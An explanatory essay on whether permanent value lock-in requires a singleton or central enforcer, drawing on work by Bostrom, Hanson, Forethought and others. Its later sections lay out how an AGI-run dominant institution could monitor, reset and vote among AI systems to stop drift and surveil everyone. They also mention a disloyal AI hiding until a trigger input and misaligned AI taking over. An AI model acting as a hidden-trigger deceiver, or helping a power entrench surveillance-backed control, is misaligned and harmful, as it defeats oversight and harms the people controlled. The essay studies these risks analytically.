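# Does permanent value lock-in require a singleton or central enforcer?

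## What the question means: lock-in, singletons and enforcement

Value lock-in is a hypothetical event that greatly narrows the range of values powerful actors could hold, after which their values are very unlikely to leave that range. Writers on the long-term future mostly discuss it alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human can. AGI might allow a government or some other institution to keep the same aims for millions of years. These writers disagree about what else lock-in would require. Some hold that one actor, or one coordinated system, would have to be able to suppress every rival. Others describe how a world of several independent powers could keep its values fixed.

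*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes how a state with AGI might make its constitution last a million years. The state would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to pursue its enforcement as a goal. It would then put the AGI in charge of the country, or build all its military and police machines to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all, and occasionally reload the original to check that the working copies still had the same goals after learning new things. Forethought first considers a global hegemon, and concludes that in that setting the constitution could operate indefinitely. These measures don't address the threat from neighbours as strong as the state itself. Forethought thinks the constitution could survive even with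 such neighbours, provided that the state eventually became the hegemon or kept a stable share of world power. The remaining question is whether a state could keep such a share for a million years or would eventually have to subdue its neighbours.

The constitution could fail through internal drift or external disruption. Internal drift is change in an actor's values that comes from its learning, reasoning, succession or copying errors. External disruption is change that rivals, rebels, disasters or other people's new technology force on it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky lists reasons why no emperor or dictator has kept a society unchanged: rulers age and die, one generation replaces another, governments see little of what goes on, and the climate shifts. He expects advanced technology could greatly reduce all of these. He is less sure about competition between societies,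 since a government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside.

### When values count as locked in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful definition of lock-in. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would eventually turn out, and much less afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes keep a non-trivial probability. The paper uses the term "global value lock-in" for cases where powerful actors might at first have ended up with many different values, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and none is at all likely to adopt values from outside it.

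The probabilities here are those that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours run their course, but without being able to predict things like the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. Lock-in can narrow the range of possible outcomes without reducing it to one. Suppose twenty value systems each have a fair chance of guiding the great powers of the far future, and after some war or treaty only two of them do. Lock-in happened then, even if nobody can yet say which of the two will prevail or whether both will last.

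Strictly speaking, permanent lock-in would last until the end of the civilisation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also count lock-in that ends sooner, as long as it lasts at least millions of years and substantially changes how valuable the long-run future is. For example, lock-in that lasted a billion years, until Earth's descendants met an alien civilisation, would qualify.

The definition leaves open how many powerful actors there are. One of the paper's examples of lock-in is a future in which many independent groups send colonists in different directions and worldwide coordination becomes permanently infeasible. This locks in a feature of the world, the absence of any central power, rather than values.

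Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes the loss of humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. He sorts such catastrophes by what becomes fixed: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote his definition of lock-in, which requires that key aspects of a civilisation's future be almost impossible to change. Applying it means saying for whom change is almost impossible, and what options they have. Suppose the AGI guardians of the million-year constitution have full legal power to repeal it, but their designers built them never to want to. It is hard to say whether repeal is possible in Ord's sense. The constitution is locked in on the test of reduced uncertainty, because a well-informed observer would expect it to stay. Forethought sets aside definitions based on impossibility for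 the same reason, because rulers who could change their views and alter society, but won't, are among the central cases of lock-in.

The probabilistic definition also has drawbacks. Those who proposed it concede that it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to changing its mind. Forethought adds that it draws no clear line between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence, the lasting influence of early events on later ones, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". The definition also allows for lock-in when no particular thing stays the same. For example, if either the United States or China became the global hegemon, its system of government might later change a great deal, yet which country won could still settle much about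 the long run.

The definition of lock-in affects whether it seems to require an enforcer. People who define lock-in as an inability to change values will look for whatever removes that ability, and a power that crushes its opponents is the obvious candidate. If lock-in instead means that values are unlikely to change, they may also persist because nobody in a position to change them wants to, whether or not that involves force.

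### Hard freezing and revisable entrenchment

Hard freezing is lock-in of specific values with no working procedure for changing them. The million-year constitution would be hard-frozen if it had no amendment clause and the AGI enforced it forever as its drafters understood it. Forethought's example for a single person is a religious zealot who modifies his own mind to be so certain of his faith that no evidence could rationally change it.

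Revisable entrenchment covers values or rules that are hard to change and tend to persist, but that some working procedure can still change. The United States Constitution, for example, is hard to amend, but Americans have amended it 27 times. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes John Adams, who wrote in 1787 that the institutions then taking shape in America would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and that if they set out wrong, only accident would return them to the right path. Adams was too pessimistic at least about slavery, which Americans ended by amendment, though it also took a civil war.

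An order counts as revisable only if its amendment procedure can work in practice. A constitution that can be amended only by the unanimous vote of a billion immortal citizens is effectively frozen. Even a revisable order can amount to value lock-in if its voters are very unlikely ever to choose anything outside a narrow range.

An enforcer can protect an order that stays open to revision as well as a frozen one, so having an enforcer does not by itself freeze the order. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution able to prevent every revolution could probably still let its population change the system by voting. They think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

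### How much the word "singleton" takes in

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

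Bostrom's term "singleton" covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic whose inhabitants or their representatives decide its goals, and a superintelligent machine that only guarantees security and is almost undetectable in daily life. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count those values and everyone who embraces them as an "agency" in his broad sense, and so as a singleton. A self-enforcing moral code would also qualify if it spread everywhere and coordinated behaviour across world society. He says all of these can solve global coordination problems.

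Now compare this with global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a narrow range. If the range is narrow enough for them to agree on fundamentals, they already form a singleton by convergence. If their values differ but they all keep to one strict code of conduct, they may form a singleton through the code. The claim that permanent lock-in needs a singleton then comes close to being true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about whether anyone has to be forced. (It is not quite a tautology. Powers with different values, each safe behind defences that nobody can break, might share neither values nor a code.)

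Riedel (2021) defined lock-in in terms of a singleton in *Value lock-in notes*, two years before the publication of *AGI and Lock-in*, which he co-wrote with two others. In the 2021 definition, values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change over time, and the lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originates on Earth. This works well as a sufficient condition, but treating it as the full meaning of lock-in would make a singleton necessary by definition and so assume an answer to the question.

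The dispute worth having is about something narrower, a central enforcer, meaning one agency that can impose rules on all other actors without their consent, whether or not it governs them in other respects. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which there are several independent powers and none can impose its will on all the others. Under this definition, neither a world of converged cultures nor a world whose powers police one another under a shared code necessarily has a central enforcer.

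Assadi draws the line in much the same place, in a paper about whether human choice or competitive pressure will shape the future. Following Max Weber's account of the state, Assadi defines a world government as the holder of a monopoly on legitimate physical force, and distinguishes it from strong coordination among many powers and from a strong advantage for defenders. The International Atomic Energy Agency does not qualify, because it can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that it believes is trying to build a bomb, but it cannot use force. Global bodies that could directly enforce their decisions would be a world government.

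The boundary is still unclear. Assadi is unsure whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or many, and a similar worldwide confederation would be just as hard to classify. A rough test is whether the agency could make a powerful, unwilling member comply while the other members did nothing.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely likely

Discussions of lock-in often conflate three claims about a central enforcer: that lock-in requires one, that having one is enough for lock-in, and that having one is the most likely route to lock-in. An argument for one of these claims gives little support to the others.

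*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what would be sufficient for lock-in. It argues that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-based institution and gave it the power to defend itself against external threats, the institution could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. The paper explicitly does not claim that such an institution is necessary. It assumes something like a singleton to show that stability is feasible at least in those circumstances, and says it is plausible that the assumption would prove unnecessary in practice.

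An enforcer does not guarantee lock-in, because it may not use its ability to fix values. As Forethought notes, a dictator of the whole world might later cede power or reflect at length on what to value. Assadi similarly argues that a world government would make it possible to avoid a future dictated by competition, but would not guarantee that outcome. A world government also might not last. If it ruled for a million years and then broke up into competing states, it would have covered only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth ceases to support life.

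Forethought expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest, because AI-driven growth could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. Both could be right and lock-in could still be possible without an enforcer. One coherent case of lock-in among independent powers, however improbable, would refute the claim that lock-in requires a singleton or central enforcer, but it would barely weaken the claim that this is the most likely route.

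### What is fixed, and where

An institution might lock in only the rules for changing values, rather than particular values as the million-year constitution does. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's examples of goals that AGI could preserve include a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, and a requirement that future decisions always be democratic. Under the democratic requirement, policies and even moral opinions could change greatly while the procedure stayed the same.

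A division of resources can also become locked in. Forethought describes a future in which star systems are far easier to defend than to seize, so whoever holds them at the start can keep them. The owners might trade some away or change their minds about how to use them, but the initial allocation would still strongly influence the final one. Such a division locks in values only if the owners' values also stay fixed.

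The answer also depends heavily on whether the lock-in has to hold in one territory (local lock-in) or cover all powerful actors (global lock-in). A state that wants only local lock-in has to avoid conquest and internal drift, but its neighbours can believe what they like. The case for an enforcer is much stronger for global lock-in, because a state that wants its constitution to hold everywhere has to deal with every neighbour who disagrees, whether by force, bargaining or persuasion.

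However, local lock-ins can add up to a global one. Suppose ten powers divide the accessible world, each freezes a different constitution, and none can conquer another. All powerful actors then hold values from a set of ten and are unlikely to adopt values outside it. If many more outcomes were open before, this meets the definition of global value lock-in, even though no single constitution or ruler governs everywhere.

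Whether ten such powers could stay safe from one another for a million years depends partly on what remains to be invented, since a defence that works today may fail against a weapon invented next century. Forethought therefore considers technological maturity important. This is the hypothetical point at which civilisation has invented all the major technologies that are possible. After it, no new discovery can upset an existing arrangement, and disruption should slow well before it as inventors run out of things to invent. A balance of power that still holds at technological maturity is much more likely to last than one struck earlier. States therefore have the most reason to fear their rivals in the years before maturity.

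## The argument that rivals must be suppressed

A state can lose to its neighbours without a surprise attack or a single lost battle, if they grow slightly faster than it does for long enough. This is the main reason for thinking that permanent lock-in needs a central enforcer. The argument has four premises:

1. Holding values fixed costs a power some growth or military strength that rivals without such commitments can have.
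2. The cost compounds, so a small one becomes large over long periods.
3. A power whose share of the world's resources keeps shrinking eventually loses everything to its rivals, or becomes too small to matter.
4. Only an agency above all the competitors can stop this.

If all four are true, costly values can last for millions of years only under such an agency.

The spread of farming is a historical example of the first three. In Assadi's account, farming fed more people on the same land than foraging did, so farmers tended to win when growing populations brought the two groups into conflict over land. Early farmers were badly nourished and often ill, and Assadi thinks most people would have rejected the change if they could have chosen. Foragers still had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. No Stone Age authority could have protected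 foragers everywhere, so we cannot tell from this case whether they needed one.

### From costly values to a singleton

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues for the fourth premise. He imagines uploads, digital copies of human minds, that buy more and more of their thinking from specialised modules because the modules do it more cheaply. Uploads that insist on doing their own arithmetic or running their own lives gradually lose out. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings in it. In a second scenario, the survivors are conscious but do nothing except repetitive work, because humour, love and games no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom calls agents who keep their consciousness and these interests "eudaemonic". He asks what it would take to prevent these scenarios if competition led to them by default, but does not claim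 that either will happen.

He sees two possible remedies. The first is to prevent the more competitive agents from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop random copying mistakes, but new kinds of agent might still emerge through learning, enhancement or unexpected combinations of modules, and a society that banned all of these would be completely static. Prevention would also come too late if some of the original population were already willing to copy themselves endlessly and give up their leisure. The second remedy is to change the conditions of competition, for example by taxing outsourcing, subsidising eudaemonic minds and banning the most dangerous types of agent.

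A single country could pass such laws. But unless they happened to maximise its output, it would fall behind countries without them. Selection would then act among countries instead of among individuals. Bostrom expects countries with these laws to become marginal or extinct, or to repeal the laws to keep up. A country that foresees its decline might repeal them before the decline begins. A singleton avoids this problem because it has no outside competitors. The same reasoning applies to any values that put their holders at a competitive disadvantage, including those in a constitution meant to last a million years.

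However, the argument does not show that a central enforcer is necessary. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, and he describes how one might form without a conqueror. In a general war for resources, advanced agents might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to one side, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and by controlling their own motivation. Coalitions would then bargain for the support of unaffiliated agents, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side on good terms. Their security would last indefinitely, since by assumption no member could switch sides. Bostrom says this alliance could enforce basic laws on its members. It would have to deal with new agents that arose inside it, but it is unclear how much force it would need against founding members who cannot change their allegiance.

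### How fast a small cost compounds

Suppose one power has fixed values and its rivals do not. The rivals' resources grow at a rate *g* per year, and those of the first power at *g* − *s*, where *s* is its disadvantage. If the ratio of its resources to theirs is *r* at the start, then after *t* years it is

*r* × e^(−*st*).

The growth rate *g* drops out, so only the difference matters. With a disadvantage of 0.1% a year, the ratio halves about every 700 years. If the power starts even with its rivals, the ratio falls to about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. With a disadvantage of 0.01%, the same fall takes 100,000 years. For the power to still have half as much as its rivals after a million years, its disadvantage could be no more than about 0.7 parts in a million a year, far too small to show up in any country's growth statistics.

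This calculation assumes that the disadvantage persists. If the same values help in one century and hurt in the next, their average effect matters, and it might be close to zero. Assadi suggests that something like this has weakened selection in modern times, because technology changes too quickly for any set of practices to stay advantageous long enough to spread everywhere. Selection could become stronger again if invention slowed down. A technologically mature power has less to fear from a surprise weapon, but a small disadvantage could then last as long as the competition does.

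The calculation also assumes that each power grows in proportion to its size. That can't go on forever, because nothing travels faster than light, and Bostrom notes that even colonisation at light speed would add resources only polynomially. If two powers expand into empty space in opposite directions, one of them 0.1% more slowly, the slower one always has about 99.7% of the other's volume. So the second premise can fail where distance limits growth.

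Compounding can continue without overall growth, though, if some agents replace others. Bostrom thinks uploads might double their numbers in days. Suppose a generation takes ten days and one type of upload leaves 0.1% fewer successors than another. After 10,000 generations, or about 274 years, the ratio of the first type to the second has again fallen to about 1 in 22,000. This requires resources to pass from the first type to the second. Whether they would depends on how well the first type can hold on to what it has.

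### Losing everything, or only losing ground

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. In the first, the winners gradually take the losers' resources until the losers die out. In the second, the losers survive, perhaps without declining in number, but their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could hold off much stronger competitors forever. He thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if they could, because the competitors would use up resources that might have supported more worthwhile lives. Strict enforcement of property rights might confine the loss to resources that the eudaemonic agents never owned.

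The distinction matters for lock-in. A power with one part in 22,000 of a galaxy of 100 billion stars would still have about 4.5 million stars, more than enough to maintain a constitution. Bostrom objects to the second case because too little of the universe is put to good use, but the losers' values could still last indefinitely where they live.

However, a state that became this much smaller than its rivals would fail to achieve global lock-in, because it would have little influence over what they value. Its local lock-in would be in danger only if its neighbours were able and willing to take what it already holds.

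### The race for unowned space

The effect of competition is probably strongest where nobody owns anything yet. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of interstellar colonisation in which "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and send out more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first gets them. In simplified notation, the number of successful landings that a colony at the front of the wave can expect from its seeds is

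*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

where *R* is the resources it has available for seeds at launch, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. A colony that waits longer before launching has more resources, but it loses time. Seeds that fly faster or further tend to cost more or to die more often. Colonists at the front must travel at the highest average speed they can sustain without dying out, meaning the highest speed at which *G* is at least 1.

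Hanson shows that *G* must then equal 1. Suppose a colony could launch 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survived, so that it would leave two successors on average. Its descendants could launch a little earlier or fly a little further and still replace themselves, and they would overtake the other colonies and form the new front. This can go on until each colony leaves just one successor on average, with no surplus to spend on anything except speed. Hanson compares colonists at the front to a wildfire passing through a commons, and concludes that they will come to care mainly about whatever keeps them there.

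So a power at the front of the colonization wave falls behind immediately if it devotes any resources to its constitution. But a power that falls behind in Hanson's model is not necessarily destroyed. The wave leaves behind large quiet regions with vast unused resources and an occasional untouched star system. A community with no interest in the race might live there for a very long time, although Hanson says that slower waves of colonists could follow and that he has not studied them much.

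The result also depends on colonists having varied or changeable values, on colonies being free to act on them, and on the process running for long enough. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so go through many generations, which gives selection many chances to act. Long-range settlement would involve few generations, and competitive pressure might then lead to different strategies.

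An authority that wanted to prevent the race would have to act early. In emails with Wei Dai in March 1998, Hanson explained that if anyone slipped ahead of the wave, the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai thought the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. These might be agents of a central power or simply neighbours who police one another. Hanson (2008) wrote that the kinds of personality our descendants have will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, which also leaves open whether anyone is in charge.

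### What has ended past regimes

Rivals can also end a regime suddenly, whatever its rate of growth. If the chance of disruption is *p* every year, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an even chance of lasting a million years, *p* must be under about 7 in 10 million. At a risk of 1% a year, a regime has an even chance of lasting only 69 years. For comparison, *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. That is about one in a million a year, which is already slightly too high. (The paper argues that a well-prepared AI civilisation could survive most of these disasters.)

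The risk can start higher than this, provided it falls quickly. If it began at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the regime would have about an 82% chance of never falling. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly suggests, without calculating the odds, that an institution could at first aim to last a few decades and use that time to make itself stable for centuries. But a state cannot reduce the risk from rivals through internal changes alone.

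*AGI and Lock-in* describes four causes of instability in past governments, which overlap and are not meant to be exhaustive. Foreign intervention is the clearest example of a threat from rivals. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also destabilise a state without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

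Suppressing every rival would remove all of these threats and make stagnation safer. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, says that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate economically and scientifically without falling behind anyone. Its officials could then avoid all change, which is much easier than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

Ageing and death are another cause, and suppressing rivals does not prevent them, because even a ruler of the whole world would grow old. It is unclear how important this cause has been. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power before old age and those who die in office are succeeded by people with different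 ideas.

New technology has also changed which values do well. Farming brought people together in larger groups, favoured hierarchy, and probably made people more accepting of it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. A power without rivals need not worry that a foreign state will adopt a new technology and the values that suit it, then overtake everyone else. But an invention at home might still change what its own people believe. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such a change would not bring down a dominant coalition with enough loyal AI systems, since no new technology is likely to give a powerless faction a large enough advantage.

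The remaining cause is internal rebellion. Some rebellions succeed even though the regime's supporters fight them throughout, and a regime with overwhelming force could put these down. Others succeed because the army or security forces take part or stand aside. More force doesn't protect against this second kind, because the regime would need those same people to use it. As a remedy, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes replacing soldiers and officials with AGI systems that share the institution's goals.

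A state could adopt several of these remedies, such as ending ageing among its leaders or automating its army, without ruling anyone else. So the historical case for a worldwide enforcer rests mainly on foreign intervention and foreign control of technology.

### Immortality and conquest

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* argues that AGI could let those in power lock in their values indefinitely, because software can be copied exactly and can last forever. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that the book conflates two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation from them. In the other, nobody takes over, and competition in a stable universe eventually makes the fittest values the most common.

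Hanson says that immortality does not guarantee a takeover, since it is easy to imagine a decentralised world of competing immortals. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria certainly compete. Immortality does not guarantee stable values either. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly, and people change their values within a single lifetime. Software is immortal too, but programmers keep changing what it does and it tends to decay.

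Hanson infers that MacAskill must be assuming a power that somehow keeps its values stable and then imposes them everywhere. Of the scenarios in the book, he thinks only "foom" could produce such a power. In that scenario, one AI improves itself so quickly that it soon becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined. Hanson has long been sceptical of this. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, though values that lasted until then would still count as locked in.

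His examples show that immortality is not enough. But they don't rule out stable values in a system designed to keep them stable, and none of the organisations he mentions could compare its current members with exact copies of its founders. The inference about conquest also goes beyond the passages he quotes from MacAskill. MacAskill says that the absence of competition would remove "one reason" for values to change, and that conquest may be the most likely way for one value system to become dominant. Neither claim implies that lock-in requires a conqueror.

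Hanson doesn't recommend an enforcer either. MacAskill would like international rules that limit competition between countries, so that humanity has time to reflect before settling on any values. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under central bodies that could regulate competition than under competition. He thinks MacAskill overlooks the danger that such bodies would cause the lock-in MacAskill wants to avoid.

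### Values that would win anyway

Hanson's second process shows a limit of the argument for suppressing rivals. Values that help their holders compete do not need an enforcer, because anyone who abandons them falls behind. The colonists at the front of his interstellar wave are an extreme case, since they might keep the same priorities for as long as there are empty stars to reach, without any authority over them. Assadi describes how, if technology eventually stopped changing, one set of practices might likewise remain the most advantageous, and so dominant, indefinitely.

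It is debatable whether this would count as lock-in. If competition would lead to the same values from almost any starting point, there was never much uncertainty about the outcome to reduce. But if people could have stopped the competition and failed to, the moment they lost the chance might count as lock-in.

The argument therefore applies to values that would lose to rivals if those rivals were not suppressed. How many values this includes depends on the first premise, since a power that can hold its values without a competitive disadvantage will not fall further behind over time because of them.

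### Three ways to stop the competition

Even for values that would otherwise lose, the fourth premise may be false. Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an "evolutionary future", his term for one where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Independent powers could jointly refrain from them through strong multilateral coordination. If defence had a strong enough advantage over offence, each power could ignore what the others were doing.

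Assadi gives the fishers of Alanya in Turkey as an example of coordination. In the 1970s they developed a way to prevent overfishing. They limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered locations. Each licensed fisher drew a location by lot and then moved one place along every day. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves, without any outside power. A fishing community is far smaller and less dangerous than a group of great powers, so the example shows only that coordination doesn't always need a higher authority.

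He suggests the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean as an example of defence. Farmers displaced foragers from the good land of the major continents, but people on the most isolated islands could keep foraging whatever happened elsewhere. The sea protected them without any agreement, but only until ships could reach them, so a lasting defence would have to withstand later inventions. Assadi leaves open whether technology will ultimately favour defence. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) consider a future in which it does and different value systems divide the resources of space among themselves.

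Bostrom and Assadi disagree less than they seem to, because Bostrom's broad sense of "singleton" covers the first of Assadi's conditions and at least the strongest forms of the second. They differ mainly over defence. Bostrom thinks a local power that accepts lower productivity will end up marginal or extinct, or will have to change its policies. But with a strong enough defence, such a power might become marginal and still keep its values.

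Assadi also offers a way to estimate the chance of an evolutionary future. If one is inevitable without any of the three conditions, its probability must be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

This is only a lower bound, because an evolutionary future could still come about if one of the conditions held. The estimate also leaves out extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI, so it would be lower for anyone who takes those risks seriously. It would also be too high if some unconstrained competition turned out to be harmless, which might happen if fixed values did not put their holders at a disadvantage.

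Assadi doesn't put numbers on the three factors. He wants to show how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the possibility. To bring the bound down to 1% with equal confidence at each step, they would need to be about 78% sure of a world government, of strong coordination if there is no world government, and of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither.

The same method gives a rough idea of how much depends on a central enforcer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each condition has an even chance of arising if the ones before it do not. There is then a 50% chance of a world government, a 25% chance of strong coordination without one, a 12.5% chance of a defensive advantage alone, and a 12.5% chance of none of the three. On these figures, worlds with no central enforcer account for three-sevenths of the chance of stopping the competition. The share would be zero if rivals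 could never bind themselves and defences always failed in the end.

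## How one dominant power could hold values fixed

A world government that had suppressed every rival would still have to keep its own aims from changing. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a detailed design for doing this. It starts with a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic superiority, can make any number of AI systems that reliably share its goals, and tries to stay in power for as long as possible. The institution would:

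1. record its values in stored minds;
2. protect those minds with error correction, and keep copies in many places;
3. give every essential job to AI systems that share the values;
4. consult freshly reset copies of the stored minds about hard cases;
5. have many systems vote, so that random drift cancels out;
6. watch anyone who might be able to challenge it.

The surveillance protects the institution from external disruption. The other measures mainly prevent internal drift.

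### Storing values without errors

Written rules leave some questions unanswered. When a new technology creates a moral problem, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about it, and they wrote too little for us to work out what they would have said. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an upload of one of the founders, or an AGI that had discussed the values with them at length and learned how those values would apply to unusual cases.

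Stored bits occasionally flip, but a computer can repair them by keeping several copies of each bit and restoring the majority value. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, and the computer makes repairs once a day. With only one copy, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would pick up about 29 trillion errors in a million years. With three copies, it would pick up about 900. With five, the chance of even one error would be about 1 in 34 million.

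More efficient codes can do this with less storage. Computers can also correct errors in calculation by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result. The extra hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of *w* steps takes roughly *w* log *w* steps with error correction.

These methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits the whole computer would violate that assumption. The institution therefore needs copies at distant sites. If it has five sites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction on any given day, and replaces a lost copy within a day, the chance of losing all five at once during a million years is about 1 in 2.7 million. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack would then be likely to destroy the record.

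### Giving the essential jobs to AI

Human officials want things besides their institution's success, such as survival and status. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could eventually be more reliable. Developers could design it to pursue the institution's goal more single-mindedly, test it in many simulated crises, and perhaps read its thoughts. They don't yet know how to align AGI (make it pursue the goals they intend), and the paper doesn't predict that they will learn how in time. If they fail but keep building more capable systems, the paper predicts that misaligned AI will end up ruling the world.

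The AGI's alignment would not have to be perfect. Founders might prefer an AGI that mostly shares their values to a long series of human successors, because the AGI would never have to hand over power, while each successor would pass the values on imperfectly. An AGI that enforces a weapons ban could differ from its designers on borderline cases as long as it stopped every flagrant violation.

Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime would have no disloyal generals and no succession problem. If loyal AI also produced its energy and goods, strikes couldn't bring it down, and only active sabotage or rebellion would threaten it.

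### Stopping drift in systems that learn

Error correction can keep a file intact, but it can't stop a mind from changing as it learns, which can happen even when the computer works correctly. An AI that runs a country has to keep learning about the world. If its goals are stored separately from the rest of its thinking, new facts need not affect them. But human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that experience can shift, and AGI might be similar. Its goals would also depend on its concepts. For example, an AI ordered to protect all citizens might one day have to decide whether uploaded human minds are citizens.

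For a hard case, the institution could load the original mind again and tell it only what it needs to know. Forethought compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution. The institution could also brief several copies differently, presenting the arguments in different orders, and let them discuss the case. It would have reason to suspect drift if the verdict depended on the order of the arguments, or if a less informed copy heard an accurate summary of a better-informed copy's decision and was sure that the decision broke a rule the founders never wanted broken.

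Constant resets would make many jobs impossible because they require experience. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes that systems that have learned little should supervise those that have learned more. For example, an AI engineer might work on a problem for a long time while copies of it that had spent much less time on the problem approved or rejected each new design. The supervisors would not have to understand every decision as long as they could block the catastrophic ones.

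Majority voting among AI systems protects against random drift in their values. Suppose each of 11 systems independently has a 10% chance of having drifted, and all drifted systems vote for the same wrong answer. The majority is then wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With 21 systems, the chance falls to about 1 in 740,000. However, if one argument would persuade any system that heard it, all of them might vote the wrong way.

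Testing has a similar gap. A disloyal AI might behave well until it saw an input that testers can't produce but it can easily recognise, such as the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervising systems whenever they meet such an unprecedented input, and inspecting their internal workings for hidden plans. It says that a sufficiently determined institution could probably develop AGI transparent enough for this, but that a lot of uncertainty remains.

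If all else failed, the institution could avoid whatever caused the trouble. It could pick a safe but second-best answer to a dilemma, and train simple AI systems to recognise a dangerous argument and keep it away from other AI systems. It could even end research in philosophy, or halt technological and social change altogether. Values that wouldn't stand up to careful thought could then survive because nobody could examine them carefully. If careful thought tends to lead everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to pursue some questions could keep very different values forever.

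### What the institution would have to control

*AGI and Lock-in* is more tentative about how much control the institution would need over everyone else. The institution would have to stop others from acquiring weapons or defences strong enough to end its dominance. A group trying to build defences against a far richer opponent would probably be easy to spot. A group trying to destroy the institution would have to reach its copies all over the world. Preventing destruction on that scale might require extensive surveillance, but any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to prevent it, so this need is not specific to lock-in.

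The institution might also have to stop people from leaving for space it didn't govern. Anyone who got away could build a civilisation there and eventually become a threat. Once the institution's own colonists controlled everything within reach, there would be no ungoverned space left to escape to.

It is less clear that the institution would have to control ideas. Human regimes censor critics partly because critics could win over the supporters those regimes depend on. If people had no way of defeating a loyal AI army, their beliefs would not threaten the institution. But it might still need censorship if exposure to certain arguments could make the AI systems unstable. And if it relied on a less capable kind of AI because that kind had more stable goals, it would have to stop anyone else from building a more capable kind.

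### What it would cost to watch everyone

*AGI and Lock-in* estimates the cost of a very thorough arrangement, in which one AGI constantly watches each person or AI system that isn't reliably loyal. According to the paper, a much less thorough one would probably be enough. When the paper first appeared in October 2022, renting eight A100s, a type of Nvidia chip, cost about $10 an hour. Together they could perform between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second, probably at least as many as a human brain.

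At that price, a watcher for one person would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watchers for all 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. There were only enough chips for a few million watchers. So the paper's claim that the cost would not be insurmountable applies to a future with cheaper computing and much more wealth.

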